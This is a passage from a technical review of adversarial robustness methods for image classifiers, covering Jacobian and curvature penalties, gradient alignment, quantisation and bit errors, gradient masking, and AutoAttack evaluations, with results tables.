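| Ordinary | 99.1% | 20.7% | 88.8% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial | 99.0% | 22.4% | 88.9% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient | 99.3% | 23.4% | 88.6% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 98.6% | 29.0% | 88.9% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian | 98.4% | 34.2% | 89.2% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian and adversarial | 98.0% | 36.3% | 88.5% | 6.03% |

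The input-gradient penalty is weak when the network is confident in the correct class, even if the scores are steep. The gradient of the cross-entropy is Σ_k (p_k − y_k)∇f_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, so it nearly vanishes as p_k approaches y_k. The Jacobian of the scores, by contrast, does not shrink with confidence.

The Jacobian penalty also gave the best accuracy under FGSM on both datasets. Under JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, it did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the input-gradient penalty on MNIST. These results are from 2018 and use weak attacks. The adversarial training in the comparison barely changed the DeepFool distance, so beating it is little evidence that the penalty would beat PGD training.

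Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried penalising the Jacobians of the last two hidden layers instead of the scores, which generally made the networks less robust. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, argue against penalising each layer's own Jacobian because this restricts the network more than necessary. They cite several reports that it lowers clean accuracy and adds little robustness.

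### Random projections

Hoffman and colleagues made the full Jacobian penalty cheap enough for ImageNet, where the exact version needs 1,000 gradients per image. They draw a random direction v of length 1 in the space of scores, compute the gradient of the single number v·f(x), and use

‖J‖² = C · E[‖vᵀJ‖²],

where C is the number of classes and E is the average over v. The identity holds because a random direction has, on average, an equal share 1/C of its squared length along each score.

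If two classes have perpendicular score gradients of lengths 3 and 4, the squared Jacobian norm is 25. A single draw gives an estimate between 18 and 32, and the estimates average 25. For ten classes, the standard deviation of one draw can be as large as 1.2 times the true value, but averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces the error to roughly a tenth of that. One projection per image gave almost the same MNIST accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST and up to twice as long with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Dániel Varga and colleagues had already used the same projection in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) to improve accuracy on clean images.

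On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm of a small convolutional network from 32.9 to 1.1 without lowering its accuracy. The network withstood Gaussian noise better than networks with weight decay or dropout. It also did better under PGD, with steps of 1/255 and a limit of 32/255, and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses numerical optimisation to find a small successful perturbation. It outperformed adversarial training too, but that training used FGSM examples with ε of at most 0.01, less than a tenth of the PGD limit.

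The CIFAR-10 results were similar for noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack. With a PGD limit of 16/255, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results at larger perturbations. An 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet became more resistant to both attacks, but its accuracy under random noise did not visibly improve. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that this network already tolerated noise well. They ran the ImageNet test only once and call it preliminary.

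### When the gradient changes nearby

The Jacobian penalty enlarges the true margin much less than it shrinks the Jacobian. In Jakubovitz and Giryes's MNIST network, it cut the average Jacobian norm from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but raised the DeepFool distance by a factor of only 1.7. Smaller scores may explain part of the difference. The Jacobian norm also grew towards the boundary. On images perturbed by DeepFool, the average norm was 34% higher than on clean images for the ordinary network and 75% higher for the penalised one.

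Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculate what such growth does to the margin. Let ℓ be the loss, c the amount by which it can rise before the prediction changes, and g its gradient at the image. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the image, and its largest eigenvalue ν measures how fast the loss can curve upwards. If a quadratic function describes the loss well nearby, the smallest successful perturbation has a length of at least

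(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

In one dimension, this length is exact when the loss curves upwards. If c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the boundary is 1 away when there is no curvature, as the linear estimate predicts, but only 0.5 away when ν = 4.

If a penalty reduces the gradient to 0.1 but leaves ν at 4, the linear estimate rises to 10, while the true distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.68. Even a gradient of zero would increase it only to 0.71. If training reduces the gradient to 0.1 and ν to 0.04, the true distance becomes 5. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can hinder an attack without making a network more robust, a problem called gradient masking.

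Curvature also explains why a one-step attack can be misleading. FGSM follows the gradient at the original image, so it works well only if the gradient keeps pointing in a useful direction. On an ordinary 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, with ε = 4/255, accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM but 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning on DeepFool examples, which greatly reduced the curvature, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The Laplacian network has a large gap like the ordinary network's, with accuracy of about 50% under FGSM and 5% under PGD.

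### A penalty on curvature

To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, in a method they call CURE. The full Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 rows and columns, so they measure curvature in a single direction, with the penalty

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², where z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖.

One curvature penalty compares the loss gradient at the image with the gradient a short step h away in the FGSM direction. It uses that direction because the loss tends to curve strongly along its gradient. The step must be finite because the scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives at a single point are zero.

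The penalty takes two backward passes through the network for each update, compared with about ten for strong adversarial training. Twenty passes through the training data were enough to fine-tune an existing network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised the step size h to 1.5. They give pixel values as running from 0 to 255, but on that scale the step would change each value by only 0.03. They probably measured h on a scale from 0 to 1, where the step changes each value by about 7/255. This is close to the limit of ε = 8/255 for the attack in the table, which used 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10.

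| Network and test images | Ordinary | CURE | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, against a ten-step attack at ε = 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% accuracy, compared with 0.9% for ordinary training and a published 33% for adversarial training. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, increasing the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from changes in the output, left accuracy at 44.5%. These results make obvious gradient masking unlikely. However, the tests date from 2018, two years before AutoAttack, and did not include random noise.

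The evidence for CURE is much stronger than for the earlier penalties, because the network gains substantial accuracy under a many-step attack without training on attacked images. CURE still does worse than PGD training on both networks, and it lowers clean accuracy by more than ten points. The quadratic formula gives no certificate, since the loss may curve more sharply beyond the point where CURE measures it.

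*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives bounds on a network's curvature that hold for every input, and uses them both to certify robustness and as a training penalty. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the network's bound is the sum of the layers' bounds, so ten layers with a bound of 0.5 each give a bound of 5. The layers need smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU.

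### Aligning gradients with features

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, control the gradient's direction instead of its length. At each chosen layer i, with representation F_i, their loss adds

β_i · (1 − cos(∇_{F_i} loss, F_i)),

where β_i sets the weight of the term and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The penalty is zero when the gradient points the same way as the representation. A small perturbation perpendicular to the representation then has no first-order effect on the loss. Lin and colleagues argue that perturbations parallel to an image mostly strengthen or weaken features already present, which networks tolerate well.

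This reasoning is incomplete because a step of length ε along the gradient raises the loss by about ε‖∇loss‖ whichever way the gradient points. Alignment changes which direction raises the loss most, but does not by itself reduce that increase. The penalty also does not constrain curvature, so a step perpendicular to the gradient may still raise the loss if it is large enough for the gradient to change direction along the way.

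Lin and colleagues tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five training runs. They attacked only images that all the compared networks classified correctly. In the table, APGD stands for AutoPGD, whose targeted version pushes the image towards particular wrong classes. The Square attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses no gradients.

| Attack | Ordinary | PGD training | Alignment at one layer | Alignment at three layers |
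|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4% | 53.2% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 73.2% | 74.6% |
| APGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Square | 8.1% | 27.9% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% | 19.4% |

The published results omit the perturbation sizes, which makes them hard to compare with other work, but networks can be compared within each row because the attack is the same. DeepDefense beats PGD training by a wide margin on the other attacks but falls behind on targeted APGD. An attacker can choose the most effective method, so the lowest figure in each column matters most.

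Lin and colleagues also report that DeepDefense and the undefended network both reach about 86% accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack normally includes targeted APGD, which fooled the undefended network on every image, so this run must have used a much smaller perturbation or failed to work properly.

DeepFool and similar attacks reportedly needed perturbations 20 to 30 times larger against DeepDefense. The paper's own explanation is that alignment makes DeepFool search along the direction in which the network is most robust. That describes gradient masking, since a smaller perturbation may exist in a direction the attack never tries.

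Alignment at two more layers adds 0.7 to 3 points under the four weaker attacks and nothing under the strongest, so these results give little support to the layer-wise part of the method. The alignment carries over poorly to new images. At the first layer, the cosine was about 0.94 on training images but 0.54 on test images.

### The curvature of the activation function

A network's curvature depends partly on the activation function chosen before training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls as adversarial training continues.

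Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, find that curvature can also be too low. They used three families of smooth activation functions with an adjustable parameter α, including x / (1 + e^(−αx)), whose second derivative peaks at α/2. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was highest when the peak lay between 4 and 10. The range was the same across three training methods, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for both an 18-layer ResNet and a wide 28-layer ResNet.

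The robust accuracies here were measured with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, a much stronger test than most in this section. On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, the activation function with a peak of 7 gave 54.8% robust and 87.2% clean accuracy, against 51.4% and 85.2% for ReLU. Each setting was trained only once. All the networks were also trained on attacked images, so the activation function improves adversarial training but does not replace it.

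Yu and colleagues' explanation, that a low peak leaves the network too close to linear to learn well, is less convincing than their measurements. Multiplying the input of the α = 1 function by 14 and dividing its output by 14 gives the α = 14 function. Neighbouring layers can absorb both factors, so the two settings allow the same classifiers. The difference must come from training, for instance from the initial weights or weight decay. The peak also does not determine robustness across families of activation functions, since ELU, with a peak of 1.0, reached 43.1%, while Swish, with a peak of 0.5, reached 48.1%.

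The curvature in Yu and colleagues' explanation also differs from the curvature CURE penalises. They measured how sharply the loss curves when the weights change, in networks without adversarial training. This is more directly relevant to rounding errors in the weights than to changes to the image.

### How flat a function can be

Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, ask how small the slope can be for a given level of performance. They connect points in the input space and use the Laplacian to smooth the output between neighbours, whatever their classes. Despite the similar name, their method has little in common with Laplacian networks, which compare classes at hidden layers.

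They look for the function with the lowest expected loss among all those with a Lipschitz constant of at most α. In the solution, smoothing acts only where the slope has reached α. The practical version chooses an output vᵢ for each sampled point Xᵢ, subject to

|v_r − v_s| ≤ α|X_r − X_s|

for every connected pair. They illustrate it on a two-dimensional chequerboard with two classes, using graphs of 125 to 500 points, and not on a neural network.

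For any permitted expected loss, there is a smallest Lipschitz constant that achieves it. This lower bound depends only on the loss function and the data distribution, so no architecture or training method can go below it without increasing the loss.

For example, if two images 0.2 apart have different one-hot labels, fitting both labels exactly requires a slope of √2/0.2, or about 7.1. Outputs of (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) need only half that slope. The loss is higher, but the network still classifies both images correctly. The bound therefore limits how flat a function can be at a given loss, but it does not by itself force a choice between accuracy and a wide input margin.

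## Low-precision weights and lost activations

Penalties on gradients and curvature make a network less sensitive to changes in the image, but errors in its weights or activations can also make it misclassify an unchanged image. Small devices often store weights in 8 bits or fewer, which adds rounding error, and running memory at low voltage to save energy can flip stored bits. Later layers amplify these errors just as they amplify changes in the image, so penalties that limit amplification might reduce the effect of both.

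### How rounding errors grow

Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest level on a grid. With 5 bits and weights between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.065 apart, so rounding moves each weight by at most half that distance.

Suppose an error of length 0.01 passes through ten layers. If each layer stretches distances by a factor of 1.5, the error grows to 0.01 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 0.58. If no layer stretches distances, it stays at 0.01 or less. But in a quantised network, every layer adds an error of its own. If each adds 0.01 to its output, the total can reach 1.13 with the stretching and 0.10 without it. Layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 prevent the exponential growth, but the errors still add up.

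An input margin directly covers only rounding of the input image. Reducing a CIFAR-10 image to 5 bits per colour value moves each value by at most 0.016 and the whole image by at most 0.89, so the prediction cannot change if the input margin is larger than 0.89. The hidden-layer margin is the relevant distance for rounded activations.

Rounding a network's weights moves its decision boundary. If the error in a layer's weights is ΔW and the representation entering the layer is h, the layer's output changes by ΔW·h, whose length is at most ‖ΔW‖ · ‖h‖. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) therefore uses the spectral norm of ΔW to measure how much error each layer adds.

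Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, follow such an error to the scores. If every weight in one hidden layer changes by at most ε, the lead of class i over class j changes by at most

ε · ‖h‖₁ · (product of the later hidden layers' norms) · ‖w_i − w_j‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and w_i and w_j are the final layer's weights for the two classes. A layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit. If only the final layer has errors, the bound is 2ε‖h‖₁. If 100 units each output 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the lead changes by at most 1.

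Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give a bound that also covers errors in several layers at once. If M is the output margin and L_θ is the Lipschitz constant of the scores with respect to the weights for a given image, any change to the weights that alters the prediction must have a length of at least

M / (√2 · L_θ).

This has the same form as the certificate for 1-Lipschitz networks, but L_θ also depends on the size of the representations, so a network can be robust to changes in the image and still be sensitive to changes in its weights. For the final layer alone, L_θ is the length of the feature vector. With an output margin of 3 and features of length 10, the weights must move a Euclidean distance of at least 0.21 to change the prediction. If that layer has 5,120 weights, rounding them with a step below about 0.006 cannot change the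 prediction.

In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) rounded the weights of a small residual network for CIFAR-10 to 6 bits. This lowered its 70% accuracy by only 0.3 points but changed 5.3% of its predictions. Among the fifth of test images with the smallest output margin (the gap between the top two scores), 24.5% of predictions changed. That fifth accounts for about nine-tenths of all the changes, so the margin is a good guide to which predictions are at risk. Enlarging the margin in training would not necessarily protect those predictions, because scaling up the scores also scales up their errors.

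### Laplacian networks with coarse weights and missing activations

Lassance and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with 5-bit weights and, separately, with 25% or 40% of activations lost after every block. They averaged the lost-activation results over 40 runs. The Laplacian network had the highest accuracy in every case. At 40%, the Parseval network's accuracy collapsed, falling below that of the ordinary network. Combining the two methods gave lower accuracy than the Laplacian penalty alone.

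The journal version plots these results without listing the accuracies. Its introduction reports that the penalty raised median accuracy by 48% relative to ordinary training and 26% relative to Parseval training, but does not specify which test. These percentages probably don't come from the 40% test, since they imply Parseval training did better than ordinary training.

Losing activations is a much larger disturbance than most of those considered so far. If the lost values are typical in size, losing a quarter of them moves the representation by half its length, and losing 40% moves it by 63% of its length. Activations are lost again after every block. The d/K argument is most useful for small perturbations, so it does little to explain why the Laplacian network copes better.

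Lassance and colleagues suggest that the combination does worse because the two penalties conflict, but they did not test this and acknowledge that they have no direct theoretical justification for it. A conflict would also not explain why the network collapsed with the Parseval penalty alone. Orthogonal weights may discourage units from duplicating each other, so that each lost activation removes information that no other unit carries. This is also untested, although in the original experiments Parseval training did spread the variation in the data over far more dimensions than ordinary training did.

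The penalty also helped when added to adversarial training with PGD. With 40% of activations lost, it raised accuracy from 35.20% to 55.63%, while under Gaussian noise or a PGD attack it added only about one point. The 20-point gain is the largest that Lassance and colleagues report for adding the penalty to a strong existing defence.

On ImageNet32x32, the four networks classified between 44% and 52% of clean images correctly. With 15% of activations lost, accuracy fell to 2.3% for ordinary training, 3.7% for Parseval training, 7.0% for the Laplacian penalty and 5.0% for Parseval training and the penalty combined. All four networks were then close to useless, though the penalty alone did better than the combination, as it did on CIFAR-10.

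There is no comparison with dropout, the usual way to prepare a network for lost activations. The published training settings for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32x32 do not include it, so it is unclear whether the Laplacian penalty would further help a network trained with dropout.

### Defensive Quantization

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that rounding activations can make a network more vulnerable to attack, although it might be expected to help by removing small perturbations. When they rounded activations to 5 bits on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images barely changed, but accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8/255 fell by 25 points for VGG-16 and 9 points for a wide residual network.

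Rounding can erase a small difference or enlarge it. With 3 bits and activations between 0 and 6, the levels are about 0.86 apart. Activations of 1.00 and 1.07 both round to 0.86, which erases their difference. Activations of 1.25 and 1.32 differ by the same amount but round to 0.86 and 1.71, so their difference grows about twelvefold.

Lin, Gan and Han found that, after the first layer of the wide residual network, rounding to 3 bits brought the clean and attacked activations closer together for weak attacks but pushed them further apart once ε exceeded 3/255. Earlier layers amplify the perturbation before it reaches deeper ones, so rounding there is more likely to enlarge it further.

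Whether rounding removes small perturbations depends on where the activations lie. If they were spread evenly between levels a distance s apart, rounding would turn a change of d < s into a change of s with probability d/s and remove it otherwise. The mean squared change would rise from d² to ds, so rounding would increase the Euclidean error even for tiny perturbations. The reduction that Lin, Gan and Han observed presumably comes from activations that cluster away from the thresholds, such as the many values near zero after ReLU.

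They use the Parseval penalty to try to keep perturbations small enough for rounding to remove. The table gives the wide residual network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and under FGSM attack at ε = 8/255, with a penalty weight of 0.001.

| Activations | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, FGSM | With penalty, clean | With penalty, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
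| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

The penalty removes the extra vulnerability that rounding causes. It also accounts for most of the gain over the ordinary full-precision network, adding 9.8 points without any rounding. Rounding then adds about 1.8 points on average.

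The results against PGD are less favourable. At ε = 8/255 and with ten steps, the ordinary full-precision network had 1% accuracy, and the one with the penalty and 1-bit activations had 4%. Combining Defensive Quantization with PGD training raised accuracy from 44% to 50%. Neither Defensive Quantization nor the Laplacian penalty is a substitute for adversarial training, but Defensive Quantization adds more accuracy when combined with it.

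Lin, Gan and Han report no sign of gradient masking, because adversarial examples built on a separate VGG-16 gave consistent results. Their CIFAR-10 figures do not fully support this. Without adversarial training, Defensive Quantization raised accuracy under white-box FGSM from 39% to 53% but lowered accuracy on transferred PGD examples from 64% to 50%, so some of the white-box gain may come from masking. With adversarial training, accuracy rose under both kinds of attack.

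They did find clear gradient masking in an earlier defence that combined tanh activations with 2-bit rounding. After PGD training, that network had 71% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 62% under a transferred one, even though a white-box attacker can use the network's own gradients and should do at least as well.

### Quantised networks under attack since 2025

Recent work suggests that 8-bit rounding alone changes robustness much less. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) used 20-step PGD with five random restarts to test networks that classify brain recordings (EEG) by the movement a person is imagining.

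| Network | Precision | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 32-bit | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, quantisation-aware training | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| ShallowConvNet | 32-bit | 57.73% | 42.39% |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.60% | 42.08% |

Examples built on the 32-bit EEGNet worked almost as well against the 8-bit versions as direct attacks did, so masking is unlikely. Rehman and Shafique also ran the rounded networks on a small Nvidia computer, where at least 94.9% of predictions matched the simulation. The results cover one EEG dataset and may not carry over to images.

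Other studies report that quantisation improves robustness. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes work by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones. It criticises those tests for using only existing attacks, none designed for quantised hardware.

*GenoArmory* (2025) found that 8-bit weights and activations made attacks on DNA-sequence networks less successful. The effect was significant for the DNABERT-2 family of models and minimal for another family. The proposed explanation is that rounding creates flat regions in the loss, but these can also stop an attack from finding a successful perturbation that still exists.

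These results need not contradict Defensive Quantization, which used 5 bits or fewer. With activations between 0 and 6, the quantisation step is about 0.19 at 5 bits and 0.024 at 8 bits, so rounding errors are about eight times smaller at 8 bits. Neither set of results shows that quantisation is a dependable defence.

### A gradient penalty for rounding

Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, set attacks aside and asked how to keep a network accurate after rounding. If the levels are s apart, rounding changes each weight by at most s/2. For a small rounding error Δ, the loss changes by approximately

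ℓ(w + Δ) − ℓ(w) ≈ Δ·g = Σᵢ Δᵢgᵢ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Each term is at most (s/2)|gᵢ|, so

Δ·g ≤ (s/2) · ‖g‖₁.

In the worst case, every weight moves by s/2 in the direction that raises the loss, as in an FGSM attack on the weights. If g = (0.3, −0.4) and s = 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. The same reasoning applies to activations, so the method penalises ‖g‖₁ for both. The step s does not appear in the penalty, so one trained network can be used at several bit widths.

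Alizadeh and colleagues argue that penalising the gradient's Euclidean length ‖g‖₂ is not enough, because ‖g‖₁ can be up to √n times larger for n weights. This is correct for the worst case, but rounding errors are not adversarial. If they are independent and evenly spread between −s/2 and s/2, the typical first-order change is (s/√12) · ‖g‖₂, which depends on the gradient only through its Euclidean length. For ten million weights with equal gradients, the worst case is about 5,500 times larger than this typical change.

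The bound is therefore valid but does not explain why the ‖g‖₁ penalty works better in practice. Curvature, which the bound leaves out, may be part of the reason.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, where "8/4" means 8-bit weights and 4-bit activations. The last two rows show results for quantisation-aware training for a particular pair of bit widths.

| Training | VGG-like, full precision | VGG-like, 8/4 | VGG-like, 4/4 | ResNet-18, 8/4 | ResNet-18, 4/4 |
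|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.5% | 79.1% | 11.5% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Defensive Quantization penalty | 91.5% | 86.3% | 30.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| ‖g‖₂ penalty | 91.9% | 86.6% | 63.9% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ‖g‖₁ penalty | 92.6% | 89.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 87.6% |
| Quantisation-aware, 8/4 | – | 91.3% | 32.8% | 89.1% | 86.2% |
| Quantisation-aware, 4/4 | – | – | 89.8% | – | 90.0% |

The ‖g‖₁ penalty clearly outperformed the other penalties. The Lipschitz penalty from Defensive Quantization helped the VGG-like network but slightly harmed ResNet-18. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that forcing every singular value towards 1 is too strict and makes training harder.

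The ‖g‖₁ penalty requires second derivatives, which made each pass through the ImageNet training set take 4 hours 45 minutes instead of 33 minutes. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only in the last 15 passes or in a separate fine-tuning phase.

### Against quantisation-aware training

Quantisation-aware training rounds the numbers during the forward pass, so the network learns weights that still work after rounding. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) explains that rounding only after training gives the network no chance to adapt. Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so the backward pass treats rounding as if it changed nothing.

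In the CIFAR-10 table, quantisation-aware training beats the gradient penalty by 0.4 to 3.8 points at the bit widths it targets. On ImageNet with 6-bit weights and activations, an 18-layer ResNet reached 69.6% with quantisation-aware training, 66.4% with the ‖g‖₁ penalty and 63.8% with ordinary training. At 4 bits, the penalty at its usual strength left accuracy at 0.2%. A stronger penalty raised this to 55.3%, close to the 57.5% from quantisation-aware training, but lowered full-precision accuracy from 70.1% to 64.0%.

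The penalty is more useful when the bit width may change after training. A VGG-like network trained for 8/4 fell to 32.8% accuracy at 4/4 without the penalty but kept 86.0% with it. A phone that switches to fewer bits when its battery runs low could therefore use a single set of weights.

Alizadeh and colleagues did not combine their penalty with quantisation-aware training. Lin, Gan and Han came closer, as they appear to have trained their networks with rounded activations. At 4 bits, their Lipschitz penalty raised clean CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1% with activations capped at 6, and from 93.5% to 95.1% with a cap of 1. The penalty also raised the full-precision network's accuracy by 1.1 points in their main experiment, so much of the improvement at 4 bits may have little to do with rounding.

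*Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (2025) adds perturbations to the hidden features during quantisation-aware training, much as AMO does in ordinary training. The perturbations are meant to stabilise training by smoothing the loss, not to make the network resist attacks on the image.

Kiselev also tried adding a margin term to the rounding step. The term discourages rounding choices that change the gap between the top two scores on images near the boundary. With 4-bit weights on CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of low-margin images whose top two classes swapped places only slightly, from 36.0% to 35.6%. With 3-bit weights, it increased that share.

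There is stronger evidence that margins help against flipped bits. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, but flipping the leading bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps. *MCEL* (Yayla and Kumar, 2026) adds an output margin to the cross-entropy and reports up to 15% higher accuracy when 1% of bits are wrong. The tests covered networks with 1 to 8 bits. Networks with more than 1 bit often failed to train at all with a hinge loss that had worked for 1-bit networks.

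In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), a network with a hinge margin and tightly clipped weights had 10.2% error at the higher of two bit-error rates, compared with 37.6% for one with weight decay. Clipping may account for much of that difference. The paper concludes that a well-designed rounding scheme generally matters most, and that clipping and training on random bit errors can further improve robustness.

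On analogue hardware, which stores weights imprecisely, *CorrectNet* (2022) uses an orthogonality penalty to stop layers from amplifying the errors and a separate mechanism to compensate for them. Rounding can undo some of this control over amplification. *On Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks Quantization* (2024) shows that orthogonal matrices are no longer exactly orthogonal after rounding, and that the errors compound when a network applies the same matrix repeatedly. If rounding raises a matrix's spectral norm from 1 to 1.01, 200 applications can stretch a vector by a factor of 7.3. Any Lipschitz certificate must therefore use the rounded weights.

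Training on the expected disturbance is a harder baseline to beat. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that quantisation-aware training gave only modest protection against hardware noise. Adding noise during training raised the robustness score from 0.15–0.49 to 2.6–3.0, and quantisation brought no further improvement. Lassance and colleagues did not compare the Laplacian penalty with this kind of noise training or with quantisation-aware training, so its lead at 5 bits is only over networks that were not prepared for rounding.

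## Margin training under stronger attacks

Many layer-wise methods have been tested against little more than FGSM or a short run of PGD, and a network can withstand these attacks and still be easy to fool. Related methods that enlarge the input margin have been tested with AutoAttack, a much harder standard test available since 2020. Their results give some idea of how much of the layer-wise methods' reported robustness would hold up under AutoAttack.

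### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient points towards a misclassification. A defence can therefore stop it by spoiling the gradient without moving the decision boundary. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described three ways this happens. Rounding and other non-differentiable steps produce gradients that are zero or wrong, random operations change the gradient on every pass, and some computations make the gradient vanish or explode.

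They also showed how to get round each problem. An attacker can replace a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation during the backward pass, a technique called BPDA, or average the gradient over many random draws. Of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference, seven relied on spoiled gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

Losses that keep raising the output margin are prone to vanishing gradients. Once the correct class's score leads by about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. The cross-entropy gradient then misdirects an attack, because it no longer includes the direction that lowers the correct score. At a lead of about 100, the whole gradient rounds to zero.

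### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks and count an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of AutoPGD. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy loss, while targeted APGD uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third attack, targeted FAB, searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square, does not use gradients.

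The scale-free loss is a remedy for vanishing gradients. Its untargeted form is

−(f_y − max_{j≠y} f_j) / (f_(1) − f_(3)),

where f_(1) and f_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and its closest rivals score 4 and 2, the loss is −6/8 = −0.75. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.75, whereas the cross-entropy would become too flat to follow.

AutoAttack became a standard test partly because it needs no tuning, so nobody can weaken it by choosing poor settings. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published networks. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than ten percentage points. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as the benchmark most researchers consider the most reliable.

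*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack's four attacks for an 18-layer ResNet trained with a fast form of adversarial training. It is a good sign that the FAB and Square attacks did not succeed on any inputs that the two APGD attacks had missed.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, includes a network that uses MeanSparse, an operation that removes small deviations of activations from their mean. MeanSparse appeared to raise CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An APGD attack adapted to MeanSparse with BPDA reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

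### Which layer-wise methods have faced strong attacks

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. FGSM takes a single straight step, so it misses perturbations that can be reached only by changing direction. A short iterative attack can change direction, but it may run out of steps, settle at a poor local maximum or start where the cross-entropy has no usable gradient. Transferred FGSM avoids the target's masked gradients by using those of another network, but the perturbation is then designed for that network's boundary.

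No published AutoAttack result establishes how much the main hidden-layer methods improve robustness. Lassance and colleagues used at most 20 steps of PGD, which reduced the Laplacian network to 5.2% accuracy at a small perturbation limit. Elsayed and colleagues used FGSM and its iterated version. Wei and Ma ran the most thorough of these tests, with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts, but only on networks that also had adversarial training. The AutoAttack figure for DeepDefense is implausible because the undefended network did equally well.

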